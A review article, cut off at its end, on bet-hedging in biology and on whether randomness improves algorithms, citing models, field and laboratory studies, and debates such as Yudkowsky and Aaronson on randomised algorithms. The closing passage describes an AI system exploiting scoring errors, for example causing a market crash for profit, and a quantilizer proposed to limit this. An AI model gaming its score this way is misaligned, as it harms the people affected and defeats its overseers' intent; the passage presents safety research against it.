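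Better information can also bring diminishing returns, so a crude sensor may give much of the benefit of a precise one. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems*, Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues (2025) model cells that take time to switch and can grow in both states of the environment, at different rates. In their symmetric case, cells that match the environment three-quarters of the time get half the growth advantage that perfectly matched cells have over cells whose types are unrelated to the environment. This takes only 0.19 bits of mutual information, while a perfect match takes one bit.

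The limit set by mutual information applies when everyone receives the same cue. Rivoire and Leibler show that a population can exceed it if each member senses the environment separately. With many seeds, each with its own sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others, about 80 per cent of the seeds make the right choice every year. The growth factor is then 2.4, compared with 1.82 for a shared cue of the same accuracy. Each seed can simply follow its own signal, because the errors already spread the population across both types.

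Following signals completely works only when errors are rare enough. In Rivoire and Leibler's example of a condition that occurs one time in ten, individuals should do so as long as their sensors err less than 10 per cent of the time. With less accurate sensors, only some of the individuals that receive the signal for the rare condition should act on it.

None of these figures accounts for what an organism gives up to obtain the cue. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* discusses a result from economics that free information can never lower an organism's expected reproductive success. If an organism has to give something up to get information, it may do better not to collect it.

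Some cues, such as a seed's age, take almost no resources to obtain. In Law and Xue's model, good and bad spells both last five years on average, but bad spells vary less in length. Seeds that sprout during a bad spell leave no offspring, so the ages of the surviving seeds reflect how long the spell has lasted. Letting the chance of germination depend on age raised the long-run growth rate above that of the best fixed germination fraction. The gain levelled off once seeds could track their age past the usual length of a bad spell. If each year's conditions were independent of the previous year's, age would carry no information and a fixed fraction would again be best.

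### Mixing a response with a guess

Aphids show how an organism might combine sensing and hedging. In summer they reproduce without mating, and their numbers grow quickly. In autumn they produce offspring that lay eggs able to survive frost. They can tell roughly how close winter is from the length of the night, but the date of the first frost varies from year to year.

*Transgenerational Plasticity and Bet-Hedging* uses a simplified aphid to calculate the best response. A summer-type offspring leaves 4 descendants in mild conditions and 0.1 in winter, while an overwintering offspring leaves 1 in either. If w is the chance that winter has arrived, the best share of overwintering offspring is (3.9w − 0.3)/2.7. The mother should produce no overwintering offspring when w is below about 8 per cent, only overwintering offspring when it is above about 77 per cent, and a mix of both types in between.

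When the cue is less reliable, mothers should mix the two types over a wider range of night lengths. If winter begins on average when nights are 14 hours long, with a standard deviation of 1 hour, a mix is best only when nights last between about 12.6 and 14.7 hours. With a standard deviation of 4 hours, the range widens to about 8.3 to 16.9 hours. The best share also rises more gradually with night length when the cue is less reliable. If the cue were useless, the best share would be the same at every night length, and the mother would be a pure bet-hedger.

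In *Evolution of Stress Response in the Face of Unreliable Environmental Signals*, Arnoldini, Mostowy and colleagues (2012) separate two ways a warning signal can fail. They model organisms that can enter a protected state, which slows reproduction but improves survival under stress. One gene sets the chance of entering this state after a signal, and another sets the chance of entering it without one.

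If stress always follows a warning but some warnings are false, the organism should respond to only some warnings and never switch without one. If every warning is true but some stress comes unannounced, it should respond to every warning and also sometimes switch at random. If some warnings are false and some stress comes unannounced, growth is fastest when the organism responds to only some warnings and sometimes switches without one. A more reliable signal raises the optimal probability of responding to a warning and lowers the optimal probability of switching without one.

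Arnoldini and colleagues compare three cases and find that less reliable signals mainly lead to more unnecessary protection. Organisms protected themselves needlessly about 11 per cent of the time with the most reliable signal and about 28 per cent of the time with a signal unrelated to stress. In all three cases, they were caught unprotected about 2 per cent of the time. These figures depend on how harmful each kind of error is assumed to be. Both random and responsive switching would be less worthwhile if stress were less deadly, or if the population were spread over two places where stress struck independently.

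### Which response evolves where

*Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (Botero, Weissing and colleagues, 2015) simulates competition among all of these responses. Each of 5,000 animals has some amount of insulation, such as a thick or thin coat, and reproduces more if that insulation suits the temperature. Its genes determine whether it uses a cue about the coming temperature, whether it can readjust after it has developed, and whether chance decides between two alternative coats. Developing plasticity reduces an animal's reproduction, and so does every later adjustment. The researchers varied the reliability of the cue and the speed of the temperature cycle, and ran each combination 100 times for 50,000 generations.

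For most combinations, the same response evolved in nearly every run.

| Response | What the animals do | Where it evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible plasticity | Readjust throughout life | Good cues, fast cycles |
| Irreversible plasticity | Adjust once, while developing | Good cues, slower cycles |
| Conservative bet-hedging | Keep one coat suited to the average temperature | Poor cues, cycles short enough for each animal to meet all conditions |
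| Diversified bet-hedging | Get a heavy or light coat by chance | Poor cues, cycles so long that each life covers only part of one |
| Adaptive tracking | Keep one coat, which selection alters over generations | Poor cues, very slow cycles |

When Botero and colleagues doubled the penalties for plasticity, animals needed better cues before plasticity would evolve. When temperatures varied entirely at random, plasticity still evolved if the cue was perfect, but the animals settled on one average coat if the cue was useless. Even in an erratic environment, therefore, guessing is worthwhile only if the animals lack a good way to anticipate changes. This agrees with the model of switching cells, where greater uncertainty about the next state made an accurate sensor more valuable.

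The two models seem to disagree about timescale. Random switching does best among the cells when change is rare, but slow change in the simulation leads to adaptive tracking. The difference lies mostly in what offspring inherit. Cells pass on their type, so after a change the few suitable cells multiply until they take over. This is close to adaptive tracking, except that new types come from random switching instead of mutation. In Botero and colleagues' simulation, each diversified hedger's coat is set at random at birth, regardless of its parent's coat.

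Botero and colleagues then let population size vary and changed the environment after the animals had adapted to it. Populations often coped with large changes if the same kind of response still worked, but they were much more likely to die out when even a small change required a different kind. In one case, populations relied on reversible plasticity at a predictability of 0.3, on a scale from 0 (a useless cue) to 1 (a perfect one). Predictability was then lowered to 0.2, where bet-hedging does best. The populations shrank at once, and most went extinct before the necessary mutations appeared.

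Fast-changing, unpredictable environments are hard to live in even for populations that have adapted to them, but this explains only part of the extinction risk. Populations also died out because a new kind of response requires changes in several genes, which had to evolve while the population was shrinking. Even a move to a more predictable environment could be dangerous, since animals that had evolved to ignore cues could not quickly start using them. Switching between reversible and irreversible plasticity was much safer because it needed fewer genetic changes. The exact borders between strategies therefore depend on the genes and fitness penalties that the researchers chose. The simulation is better evidence that sudden collapses can happen than of where they would happen in a real species.

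### Random change within a lifetime

Chance can also change an individual after birth. Fruit flies tend to favor left or right turns, and this bias differs between individuals even when they are genetically almost identical. In *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026) tracked 252 flies in separate circular arenas for up to 30 days. Each fly's turning bias wandered over hours and days, without a regular cycle. They call this drift, and use "bet-hedging" only for the differences between flies at the start of adulthood.

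They also tested ten genetic lines of flies in Y-shaped mazes, three times a week for three weeks. The lines differed in how much bias varied between flies at the start and in how fast each fly's bias drifted, and a line could be high in one but not the other. Drugs that raised serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, made the biases less stable, and so did drugs that lowered it. Disabling a gene needed to make serotonin had a weaker and less consistent effect.

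These differences between lines mean that drift could evolve, but they don't show that it helps flies survive. As Maloney and colleagues acknowledge, it might be a harmless side effect of some other trait. The case that drift is useful rests on their models. In the simplest, the environment has two states, and flies whose behaviour doesn't match the current state die. The share of the population that should change its behaviour in each period then equals the probability that the environment changes, as it does for the switching cells.

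A more detailed model follows a population day by day. Each fly's chance of survival depends on how well its preference matches the environment, and flies can reproduce only once they are mature. Drift is favoured when the environment changes quickly, and fixed differences from birth are favoured when it changes slowly. A fly with a fixed preference may not live to maturity if conditions change several times before then, so species that mature later gain more from drift.

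Very rapid change favoured neither kind of variation, because conditions averaged out within each fly's life and the population did best if every fly suited the average. Slight changes had the same result because a fly suited to the average was always fairly well suited to current conditions.

Maloney and colleagues also ran the model on real records of temperature, wind, humidity and other conditions. About 12 per cent of the records favoured some drift. The researchers rescaled the records to a chosen strength of selection and also chose the age of maturity, so this figure does not estimate how often drift is useful in nature. About 98 per cent of the variation in the best strategies was in how much the flies should differ at birth, and about 2 per cent was in how much they should drift.

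## Do living things really hedge in this way?

A model can show that hedging would benefit an organism without showing that the organism hedges. Researchers have modeled the benefit of fruit flies' drifting turning bias, for example, but have no direct evidence of that benefit. In 2011 the biologist Andrew Simons proposed six grades of evidence that a trait is a hedge. The table paraphrases the version in *Modes, mechanisms and evidence of bet hedging in rotifer diapause traits* (García-Roger, Carmona and Serra, 2016), which covers studies of a single population and comparisons between populations. A study reaches a grade only if it also meets all the grades below it.

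| Grade | Evidence within one population | Evidence from several populations |
|---|---|---|
| I | Someone proposes that a trait is a hedge | The same |
| IIa | The environment varies unpredictably | Habitats differ in how unpredictably they vary |
| IIb | Individuals with the same genes differ in the trait | Populations differ in the trait |
| III | Both IIa and IIb | Both IIa and IIb |
| IV | The different types fare differently | The populations' strategies fare differently across habitats |
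| V | The trait gives an advantage when conditions fluctuate unpredictably | Each population's strategy gives an advantage in its own habitat |
| VI | The amount of hedging matches the degree of unpredictability | The same, habitat by habitat |

Variation alone reaches only IIb, because it may be noise. No organism controls its development exactly. Suppose that one date is best for sprouting, and that a plant's seeds miss it by a few days in either direction. Every miss lowers the plant's success. A hedging plant's seeds would also sprout over a range of dates, so the spread can't show whether a plant is hedging. According to de Jong, Haccou and Kuipers, molecular biologists commonly, and often wrongly, use "bet hedging" for any variation among cells.

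Variation may also be a response to a cue that researchers have missed. Simons (2014) expects plasticity and bet-hedging to evolve together, since most environments are partly predictable, but notes that biologists have usually studied them separately.

If variation among organisms is a hedge, it should increase with the unpredictability of their habitat, but there is no obvious reason for mere noise to do so. The highest grade of evidence therefore requires the amount of variation to match how unpredictable the habitat is.

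### Desert annuals

The best evidence from the wild comes from the winter annuals of the Sonoran Desert. Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, used 30 years of data on ten species to predict what fraction of each species' seeds should germinate. They adapted a seed-bank model by Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable that, unlike Cohen's, takes account of crowding. If there are n seeds per square metre this year, next year there will be

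n × [gKs₁/(1 + agn) + (1 − g)s₂].

As in Cohen's formula, g is the fraction of seeds that germinate and K is the yield per germinated seed, but here K is the yield without competitors. The chance of surviving to the next year is s₁ for a new seed and s₂ for a dormant one. Seedlings of the species compete, so the yield per germinated seed falls as more of them come up, and a measures how strong this competition is.

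Crowding makes the best germination fraction depend on what the other plants do, so Cuello and colleagues looked for the evolutionarily stable fraction. This is the fraction that, once a whole population uses it, prevents any rare mutant with a different one from spreading.

Cuello and colleagues extended the model by making the yield K depend on rainfall. For each species, they first estimated the chance that a seedling reproduces with a given amount of rain, and then the number of seeds it leaves if it does.

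The predictions explained 69 per cent of the variance in the germination fractions observed across the ten species. The model was therefore good at separating species that hedge a lot from those that hedge a little. But it usually overestimated germination, which means the plants kept more seeds in reserve than was optimal according to the model.

A statistical formula based on three traits explained 69 per cent of the variance in observed germination among species. Germination was lower in species whose dormant seeds survived well (annual survival in the seed bank ranged from 27 to 83 per cent), in species that often failed to reproduce in dry years, and in species that gained most from wet years. Cuello and colleagues fitted this formula to the observed germination fractions, whereas the evolutionary model did as well using only survival, competition and yield.

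All ten species live in the same desert community, so they differ more in how much the weather affects them than in the weather they face. The Desert Laboratory reports that species whose success varies more from year to year germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds. Random variation in germination timing would not produce this pattern.

This evidence comes close to grade VI. Its weak point is grade V, because researchers used a model built from field data to test whether dormancy gives an advantage. They did not alter the dormancy of real plants and observe them competing for 30 years. The species also differ in many ways besides dormancy, and ten species is a small number for separating the effects of several traits.

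### Evolution in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid these problems by setting the frequency of bad years themselves. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) did this with a fungus whose spores can either germinate or lie dormant. They let the fungus evolve under five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable bad years occurred.

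Their experiment tested two competing predictions. If selection favours the highest geometric mean, dormancy should evolve in proportion to the frequency of bad years, much as in Kelly's rule. If selection favours the highest arithmetic mean, no spores should stay dormant when fewer than half the years are likely to be bad.

As the first prediction held, the final share of dormant spores was proportional to the frequency of bad years across 12 genetic lineages and 88 independently evolving samples. The lineages began with different amounts of dormancy, and dormancy rose in some and fell in others, as predicted. A general tendency for dormancy to increase in the laboratory could explain the rises but not the falls.

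This is the clearest case of grade VI. It shows that selection can adjust the amount of hedging to how often bad years occur, at least when the experimenters define the bad years and keep their frequency fixed. For wild fungi, that frequency may change before selection can adjust to it.

In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) tested whether random switching could evolve in bacteria that initially lacked it. They grew 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* alternately in still and shaken broth for 16 rounds. Each round ended when some cells formed colonies that looked different from the founding cell's. The researchers then started the next round from one of these new colonies and discarded everything else.

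Most lines produced new-looking colonies by acquiring new mutations. In two of the 12, a type appeared in the ninth round whose cells switched at random between having and lacking an outer capsule. This type formed both opaque and translucent colonies, so it could always produce one that looked new. Both lines kept this ability for the seven remaining rounds. No switching evolved in the control lines, where the researchers always selected colonies with the original appearance.

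Beaumont and colleagues then repeated the procedure with one of the switching types but ignored the new colonies its switching produced. Other genotypes drove it to extinction every time. It had therefore persisted because it switched, not because it grew faster than its rivals.

The same type differed from the original ancestor by nine mutations. The last mutation alone caused switching when the researchers added it to the immediate ancestor, and reversing it stopped the switching. It also caused switching in the original ancestor, but without a significant gain in growth. When the researchers replayed a single round, switching evolved in 3 of 36 attempts from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 from the original one. A useful hedge can therefore fail to evolve if the genetic changes it depends on have not happened first.

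The experiment reaches grade V only if the rule that excluded familiar colonies counts as an unpredictable environment. The rule was quite regular in one respect, since it favored a change of appearance every time. Beaumont and colleagues compare it to an immune system that attacks the forms of a microbe it has already encountered.

Founding each round from a single colony also removed the usual penalty for hedging. A switching population grows more slowly because some of its cells are the wrong type, but the experimenters discarded its faster-growing rivals at every transfer. According to Beaumont and colleagues, rivals that did not switch would have eliminated the switching type without that step. The result shows that random switching can evolve quickly, but under conditions unusually favourable to it.

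### Cells that wait

Some bacteria survive antibiotics without a resistance gene. *Bacterial persistence as a phenotypic switch* (Balaban et al., 2004) traced this to a minority of slow-growing cells that were present before the drug arrived. These cells, called persisters, can start growing again once the drug is gone and rebuild the population. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy* (George, Wingreen and Reddy, 2025) describes them as a well-known example of bet-hedging.

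Persisters clearly fare differently from ordinary cells, which is the test for grade IV. But flask experiments do not show how unpredictably antibiotics or similar dangers arrive in nature, so on a strict reading of the scale the evidence reaches only grade IIb. The persisters' slow growth could still be a defect that happens to protect them.

*Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar division in *Haematococcus pluvialis*, a freshwater alga whose green cells either swim or lie still. The researchers started cultures with only swimming cells in fresh medium, and within three days nearly a tenth of the cells had stopped. Biologists had assumed that stress made the cells stop, but nutrients were still plentiful, so the researchers attribute the change to chance differences in gene activity.

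However, stress did affect the proportions. Mild salt made the split roughly even after a day, and stronger salt made every cell stop swimming by the second day. So the alga seems to respond to stress as well as hedge.

Tang and colleagues also mixed the two types and compared the mixtures' growth in normal conditions with their survival under stress. The last two columns of the table add a rough calculation of growth multiplied by survival, as if one normal spell were followed by one stressful one.

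| Starting population | Growth over 11 days (non-swimmers = 1) | Survival in salt | Survival in peroxide | Growth × survival in salt | Growth × survival in peroxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All swimming | 7.9 | 9.7% | 2% | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 80% swimming | 5.1 | 18.7% | 6% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 20% swimming | 2.0 | 22% | 14.3% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| None swimming | 1.0 | 48.1% | 36% | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Tang and colleagues take the intermediate results of the mixtures as support for bet-hedging, but a mixture of fast-growing and hardy cells would usually fall between the two whether or not mixing was worthwhile. The calculation is a better guide, and its answer depends on the stress. The mostly swimming mixture would do best if normal spells alternated with salt, but a population with no swimmers would do best if they alternated with peroxide. To know which strategy suits the alga, someone would have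 to measure how often each stress occurs in the ponds where it lives. Like the evidence on persisters, this study passes the test for grade IV but strictly reaches only IIb.

George and colleagues model how yeast cells respond to a change of food. When cells growing on glucose have to live on another sugar, such as maltose, some, called "recoverers", resume growth after a few hours. Others, called "arresters", stay inactive for the whole experiment, about 24 hours, and grow again only if glucose returns. Arresters grow faster than recoverers while the glucose lasts but risk being unable to grow when it runs out, so the recoverers insure the population against that change.

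George and colleagues calculated the best mix for a population whose food switches at random between the two sugars. They assumed that faster growth on the first sugar means a longer delay on the second. The best strategy never had more than two types, and whenever it had two, one was an arrester that never grew on the second sugar. A cell with an already long delay loses little by making it longer, because the second sugar will probably be gone before the cell would have recovered, and in return it grows slightly faster on the first sugar.

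In the model, a mixed population was not always best. Arresters alone did best when the preferred sugar was nearly always present, and recoverers alone did best when it was mostly absent. A single compromise type could also do best, depending on the shape of the trade-off between growth and delay.

The model predicts how the share of recoverers should vary with the length of their delay, and existing data from wild and laboratory-evolved yeasts match this prediction. The match is quantitative, but it relates one trait of the yeast to another, and grade VI requires a match with the measured unpredictability of a habitat. The experiments behind the model establish that genetically identical cells differ and that each type has its own advantage, so strictly they too reach only grade IIb.

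### Eggs that miss their first chance

The carrot cyst nematode is a worm that feeds on carrot roots. Its eggs lie in the soil inside a cyst, the hardened body of the dead mother, and many hatch only when they detect chemicals from these roots. The chemicals are a sign that a carrot is nearby, but the carrot may die before the worm matures, which takes four or five weeks.

In *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode*, Fournet, Fouville and colleagues (2025) soaked cysts in liquid from carrot roots for 30 days, stored them in the cold for four months and then soaked them again. In one-year-old cysts, 20 per cent of the young hatched during the first soaking and 60 per cent during the second. In two-year-old cysts, 73 per cent hatched during the first and 22 per cent during the second.

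The researchers then put 200 young worms on each of 125 carrot plants, using early hatchers on about half the plants and late hatchers on the rest. Early hatchers produced an average of 61 new cysts per plant, and late hatchers produced 50. The two groups' cysts did not differ significantly in size or number of young. Late hatching seems to lower success when conditions are good, as the strict definition of bet-hedging requires.

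The evidence for bet-hedging in the nematode is weaker than Fournet and colleagues claim when they conclude that their results clearly demonstrate it. They measured the penalty for hatching late but didn't test whether late hatchers do better when the first carrots die. Each age group of cysts came from only one field, so the fields could account for the difference between age groups. Many eggs in the youngest cysts may also have been too immature to hatch. The nematode evidence belongs at grade IIb, where García-Roger and colleagues place similar evidence from rotifers, in which some eggs hatch only at a second opportunity.

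### Do less predictable habitats produce more hedging?

Rotifers are tiny water animals, and many live in ponds that dry up. Their dormant eggs survive in the mud until the water returns. García-Roger and colleagues cite a comparison of ponds that found a larger fraction of eggs hatched promptly in more predictable ponds. They rate this evidence as grade III. The measure of predictability was indirect, though, because it relied on the assumption that more predictable habitats contain more diverse life.

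Evidence on two other rotifer traits is weaker. Rotifers make dormant eggs by sexual reproduction, so a clone that starts reproducing sexually early is safe if the pond dries up unexpectedly, but it grows more slowly in the meantime. Starting early could be a conservative hedge, but it would also evolve if the season were short every year, and many studies do not separate the two possibilities.

Even after sexual reproduction begins, usually no more than about 30 per cent of females take part. In a model cited by García-Roger and colleagues, a share as low as 14 per cent can yield the most dormant eggs when the season's length is unpredictable. A mother's tendency to produce sexual offspring also changes with her age. To count this as hedging, biologists would need to show that it doesn't respond to anything that predicts future conditions, and by 2016 they had not.

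In *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, Krams, Krama and colleagues (2021) compared fruit flies from Finland, where the weather is changeable, with flies from Kenya, where it is steadier. They tested the offspring of wild flies in identical laboratory conditions. Each fly chose 40 times between a lit and an unlit passage. The Finnish flies differed from one another about 65 per cent more than they would by chance if they all had the same preference, and the Kenyan flies about 30 per cent more.

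A serotonin precursor reduced the variation in Finnish flies, and a drug that blocks serotonin production increased it in Kenyan flies. Serotonin may therefore be part of the mechanism, but these results don't show that variation helps flies in Finland. The study reaches grade III as a comparison of populations. Two regions are too few to establish that weather is the cause, because Finland and Kenya also differ in food, day length and the history of their flies. The wild flies' offspring also differed genetically, so greater genetic variety could account for some of the wider spread.

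The clearest negative result comes from annual killifishes, which live in pools that dry out every year. Their eggs survive in the ground, and eggs from a single spawning can develop immediately or pause for different lengths of time. Biologists had suggested that this was a hedge against unreliable rains. *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* (Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea by raising eggs of seven species in the laboratory at three temperatures. The idea predicts that species from places with less predictable rain should have more variable development times. Some species were more variable than others, but the differences had no clear relation to rainfall.

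This result has several limitations. Six of the species came from places where the standard deviation of rainfall early in the rainy season was between 27 and 78 per cent of the average. For the seventh species it was 258 per cent, so this species alone could strongly influence any trend. Rainfall is also only a rough guide to how long a pool will last. The eggs developed in liquid instead of drying mud, and only 614 of the 2,567 survived long enough for the researchers to record a development time.

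Even so, variation alone is weak evidence of hedging. Killifishes live in a risky habitat and siblings emerge at different times, which is much the same evidence that now supports hedging in the nematode. But when Rowiński and colleagues tested the next prediction in killifishes, it failed.

### The lines that died out

Biologists can study only wild species whose lineages have survived. This creates a survivorship bias, because lineages that hedged and died out anyway are missing from the comparison. Suppose that 900 lineages hedge, 100 do not, and a tenth of each group survives. Ninety of the 100 survivors will be hedgers, even though hedging did not affect a lineage's chance of survival. To judge whether hedging helps, biologists would need to know how many lineages of each kind there were at the start.

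The objection is strongest against lists of organisms that appear to hedge. It is weaker against the desert annuals, where the evidence is that, among the survivors, the species with the most variable success keep the most seeds in reserve. Survival alone would produce this pattern only if species with too few seeds in reserve had died out more often, and in that case hedging would have helped.

Survivorship could also explain why Cuello and colleagues' model predicted too much germination. Their 30 years of data contain no drought bad enough to eliminate any of the ten species from the study. If worse droughts strike every few centuries, species that have survived them may keep more seeds dormant than would be best over the 30 years studied. But errors in the estimates of seed survival or competition could also have made the model predict too much germination.

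Laboratory evolution experiments largely avoid the bias because researchers know how many lines they started with. Beaumont and colleagues reported that ten of their 12 lines never evolved switching. The evidence from the fungus includes lineages in which dormancy declined as well as those in which it spread. No similar count exists for the wild, where a lineage that hedged against the wrong danger may have left no trace.

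## Does randomness add anything that planned diversity does not?

A bacterium can't assign roles to its neighbours, so random switching may be the only way for its descendants to remain a mix of types. A planner who directs every member could fix the proportions instead. Computer scientists have long argued over whether randomness is still useful in that case, because programmers often find that an algorithm works better with some randomness.

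### The case against noise

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that noise improves an algorithm only if some part of the algorithm is doing worse than random. His example is a lock with four positions and 20 numbers for each, which gives 160,000 combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 repeatedly will almost certainly never open it. Entering random combinations is much better, but trying every combination in order is better still. The ordered search takes about 80,000 attempts on average and never more than 160,000, while the random search takes 160,000 on average and has a 37 per cent chance of failure after that many.

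Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows enough to see that a fixed rule is worse than random can usually use that knowledge to write a better fixed rule. In one example, a neural network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones but predicts blue with 90 per cent probability. Its programmer could add random cards to the training data until the prediction falls to 70 per cent, but that would hide any pattern in the order of the cards. Making the network adjust less after each card would be better. Yudkowsky concludes that "randomness hath no power" and that natural selection gets its power from selection, not mutation.

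In a second post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes a general form of the argument from a commenter called Nominull. A randomised algorithm's expected score is an average of the expected scores of the fixed algorithms it could end up running, so at least one of those fixed algorithms must do at least as well as the randomised one.

The second post discusses a case where randomness seems to provably help. A program makes a series of yes-or-no predictions using advice from n experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, which the program halves after each of that expert's mistakes. If the program always picks the side with more total weight, and the best expert makes m mistakes, the program makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. If it instead picks each side with probability proportional to its total weight, its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln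 n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the limits are about 58 and 33.

Yudkowsky replies that both limits describe the worst case, as if an enemy had chosen each case to defeat the program. When slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong side, the fixed rule always errs, while the randomised rule errs only about half the time. But if the enemy had a copy of the random numbers, the randomised rule's lower limit would no longer hold. Yudkowsky therefore predicted that the fixed rule would do better on ordinary problems. A commenter who simulated experts with independent errors found that it did, on average.

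### What if nobody knows the odds?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, agreeing that randomness never improves the average result when the probabilities of the inputs are fixed, for the reason Nominull gave. But he often wants a guarantee that holds for every input, because he doesn't presume to know which inputs will occur.

Aaronson's example is a string of n digits, exactly a quarter of them ones and the rest zeros. The ones are all in the left half or all in the right half, and the task is to find out which. Any fixed order of looking needs n/4 + 1 looks on some string, which is 250,001 looks for a million digits. Looking in random places finds a one with probability 1/4 each time, so it takes about four looks on average, whatever the string's length or arrangement.

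Yudkowsky suggested replacing "in the worst case" with a description of a superintelligent enemy who can read everything in the program except its random numbers. The description fits the mathematics, but fixed rules can also fail badly without an enemy. Another commenter gave the example of quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly picking one item and dividing the others into those above and below it. If the program always picks the first item, a list of 1,000 items that is already in order takes about 500,000 comparisons. Picking at random takes about 11,000 on average. Lists that are already in order are common even when nobody is trying to slow the program down.

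A programmer who knew about ordered lists could pick the middle item instead, as Yudkowsky's argument recommends, but inputs the programmer hadn't foreseen could still cause problems. Randomness is most useful here when the odds are unknown in Knight's sense, because a Bayesian, who assigns a probability to every possible input, can always find a fixed rule that does at least as well by those probabilities. Finding that rule may take more computing than it saves, which Yudkowsky accepts as a practical exception.

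Both sides pointed out that the "random" numbers used in practice usually come from a fixed formula. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that randomness itself contributes nothing. A commenter replied that people use such formulas because their output lacks the patterns that typical inputs contain. Aaronson noted that most experts expected randomness to save at most a modest amount of computing time on a large class of problems, but that nobody had proved it.

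The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned a version of the sceptical view into a research programme. It wants to estimate how often a neural network would produce a catastrophic output, which random testing does badly when catastrophes are rare. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (November 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million events. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to detect it. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million trials in all, and multiply the results.

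ARC conjectures that every network's structure has a short explanation that would let a non-random method match the accuracy of random sampling in the same time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that do this for several mathematical problems with randomly chosen parts. The conjecture remains unproved for networks trained on real tasks, which are the ones that matter for safety. A commenter on *ARC progress update matching sampling* objected that the benefit comes from understanding structure, with or without sampling. ARC's example supports the objection, because it still uses random trials for each of the three events.

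### Members that cannot communicate

Identical members that follow the same fixed rule and receive the same information will all make the same choice. To produce a mix by plan, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a number, a position or an instruction from outside. If each member tosses its own coin, they can produce a mix without any contact with one another. William Cooper and Robert Kaplan analysed this kind of adaptive coin-flipping in 1982. *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (Cooper, 2013) compares the mathematics of coin-flipping with that of investment.

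When members choose their types independently at random, the group only approximates its target mix. If each of N members joins type A with probability p, the share of type A has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). The table shows this variation for a group that aims to keep 10 per cent of its members in reserve.

| Members | Standard deviation of the reserve's share | Chance of no reserve at all |
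|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 percentage points | 35% |
| 50 | 4.2 percentage points | 0.5% |
| 100 | 3.0 percentage points | 1 in 38,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 percentage points | Negligible |

In Philippi and Seger's example, an even mix of two types outgrows either type alone, because the mix's long-run growth is not an average of theirs. Nominull's argument therefore does not imply that some single type must do as well as the coins.

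The argument does work if it compares whole populations instead of single members. At least one of the mixes that coin flips might produce does as well as their average, so a planner who can count the members should set the mix exactly. Suppose there are two types of member and two equally likely conditions, each of which kills a different type. In a group of 100, random departures from an even split lower the growth factor by about 0.5 per cent a generation. In a group of ten, they lower it by about 6 per cent, even leaving out the one case in 512 where every member is the same type. Coin flips are worth using when communication or central control would reduce growth by more than these departures do, or when either might fail.

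### Opponents who can predict

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they don't, and the second player's result is the reverse. If the first player shows heads with probability x and the second with probability y, the first player's expected score is

V(x, y) = (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

Suppose the first player shows heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent who notices will always show tails, and the first player will lose 0.2 points a round on average. The opponent can exploit any other departure from one half similarly. If the first player shows heads half the time, the expected score is zero whatever the opponent does.

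John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind, with two players, a finite set of choices and one player's gain equal to the other's loss, has such a solution. His minimax theorem is

maxₓ minᵧ V(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ V(x, y).

On the left, the first player chooses probabilities knowing the opponent will respond as harmfully as possible. On the right, the opponent has to commit first. The two sides are equal, so a player who picks the best probabilities loses nothing by revealing them, as long as each actual choice stays secret. Without randomness, the equality can fail. In matching pennies, a player who must announce a definite choice first loses a point, but wins a point if the opponent must announce first.

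A planned mix is no substitute for randomness against an opponent who can learn the pattern. A player who alternates heads and tails uses each half the time, but an opponent who spots the alternation can win every round. The sequence has to be unpredictable to that opponent, though it need not come from a truly random source. A fixed formula with a secret starting number would work against anyone who could not guess the number.

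Against an indifferent environment, randomising only lowers the average score. If the second player is a biased coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, always showing heads earns an average of 0.2 points a round, while choosing at random earns an average of zero. Yudkowsky accepts randomness against an opponent but says it only protects the player from being outwitted. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds on average, whether the opponent is weak or strong.

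Under Kelly's rule, the best proportions follow the probabilities, whatever the payoffs. A game against an opponent has no fixed probabilities to follow, so the best proportions depend on the payoffs instead. If matching on heads scored three points instead of one, the first player should show heads only a third of the time. This guarantees an average of a third of a point a round, whereas showing heads more often would let the opponent lower that average by switching to tails.

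### Choosing when the score may be wrong

An AI system that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that exploits a mistake in the scoring. For instance, a system scored on its stock-market profits might cause a crash if that were profitable. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a decision rule called a quantilizer to limit this risk. The rule starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people usually do in the situation. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the work, which Taylor presented at a conference in 2016.

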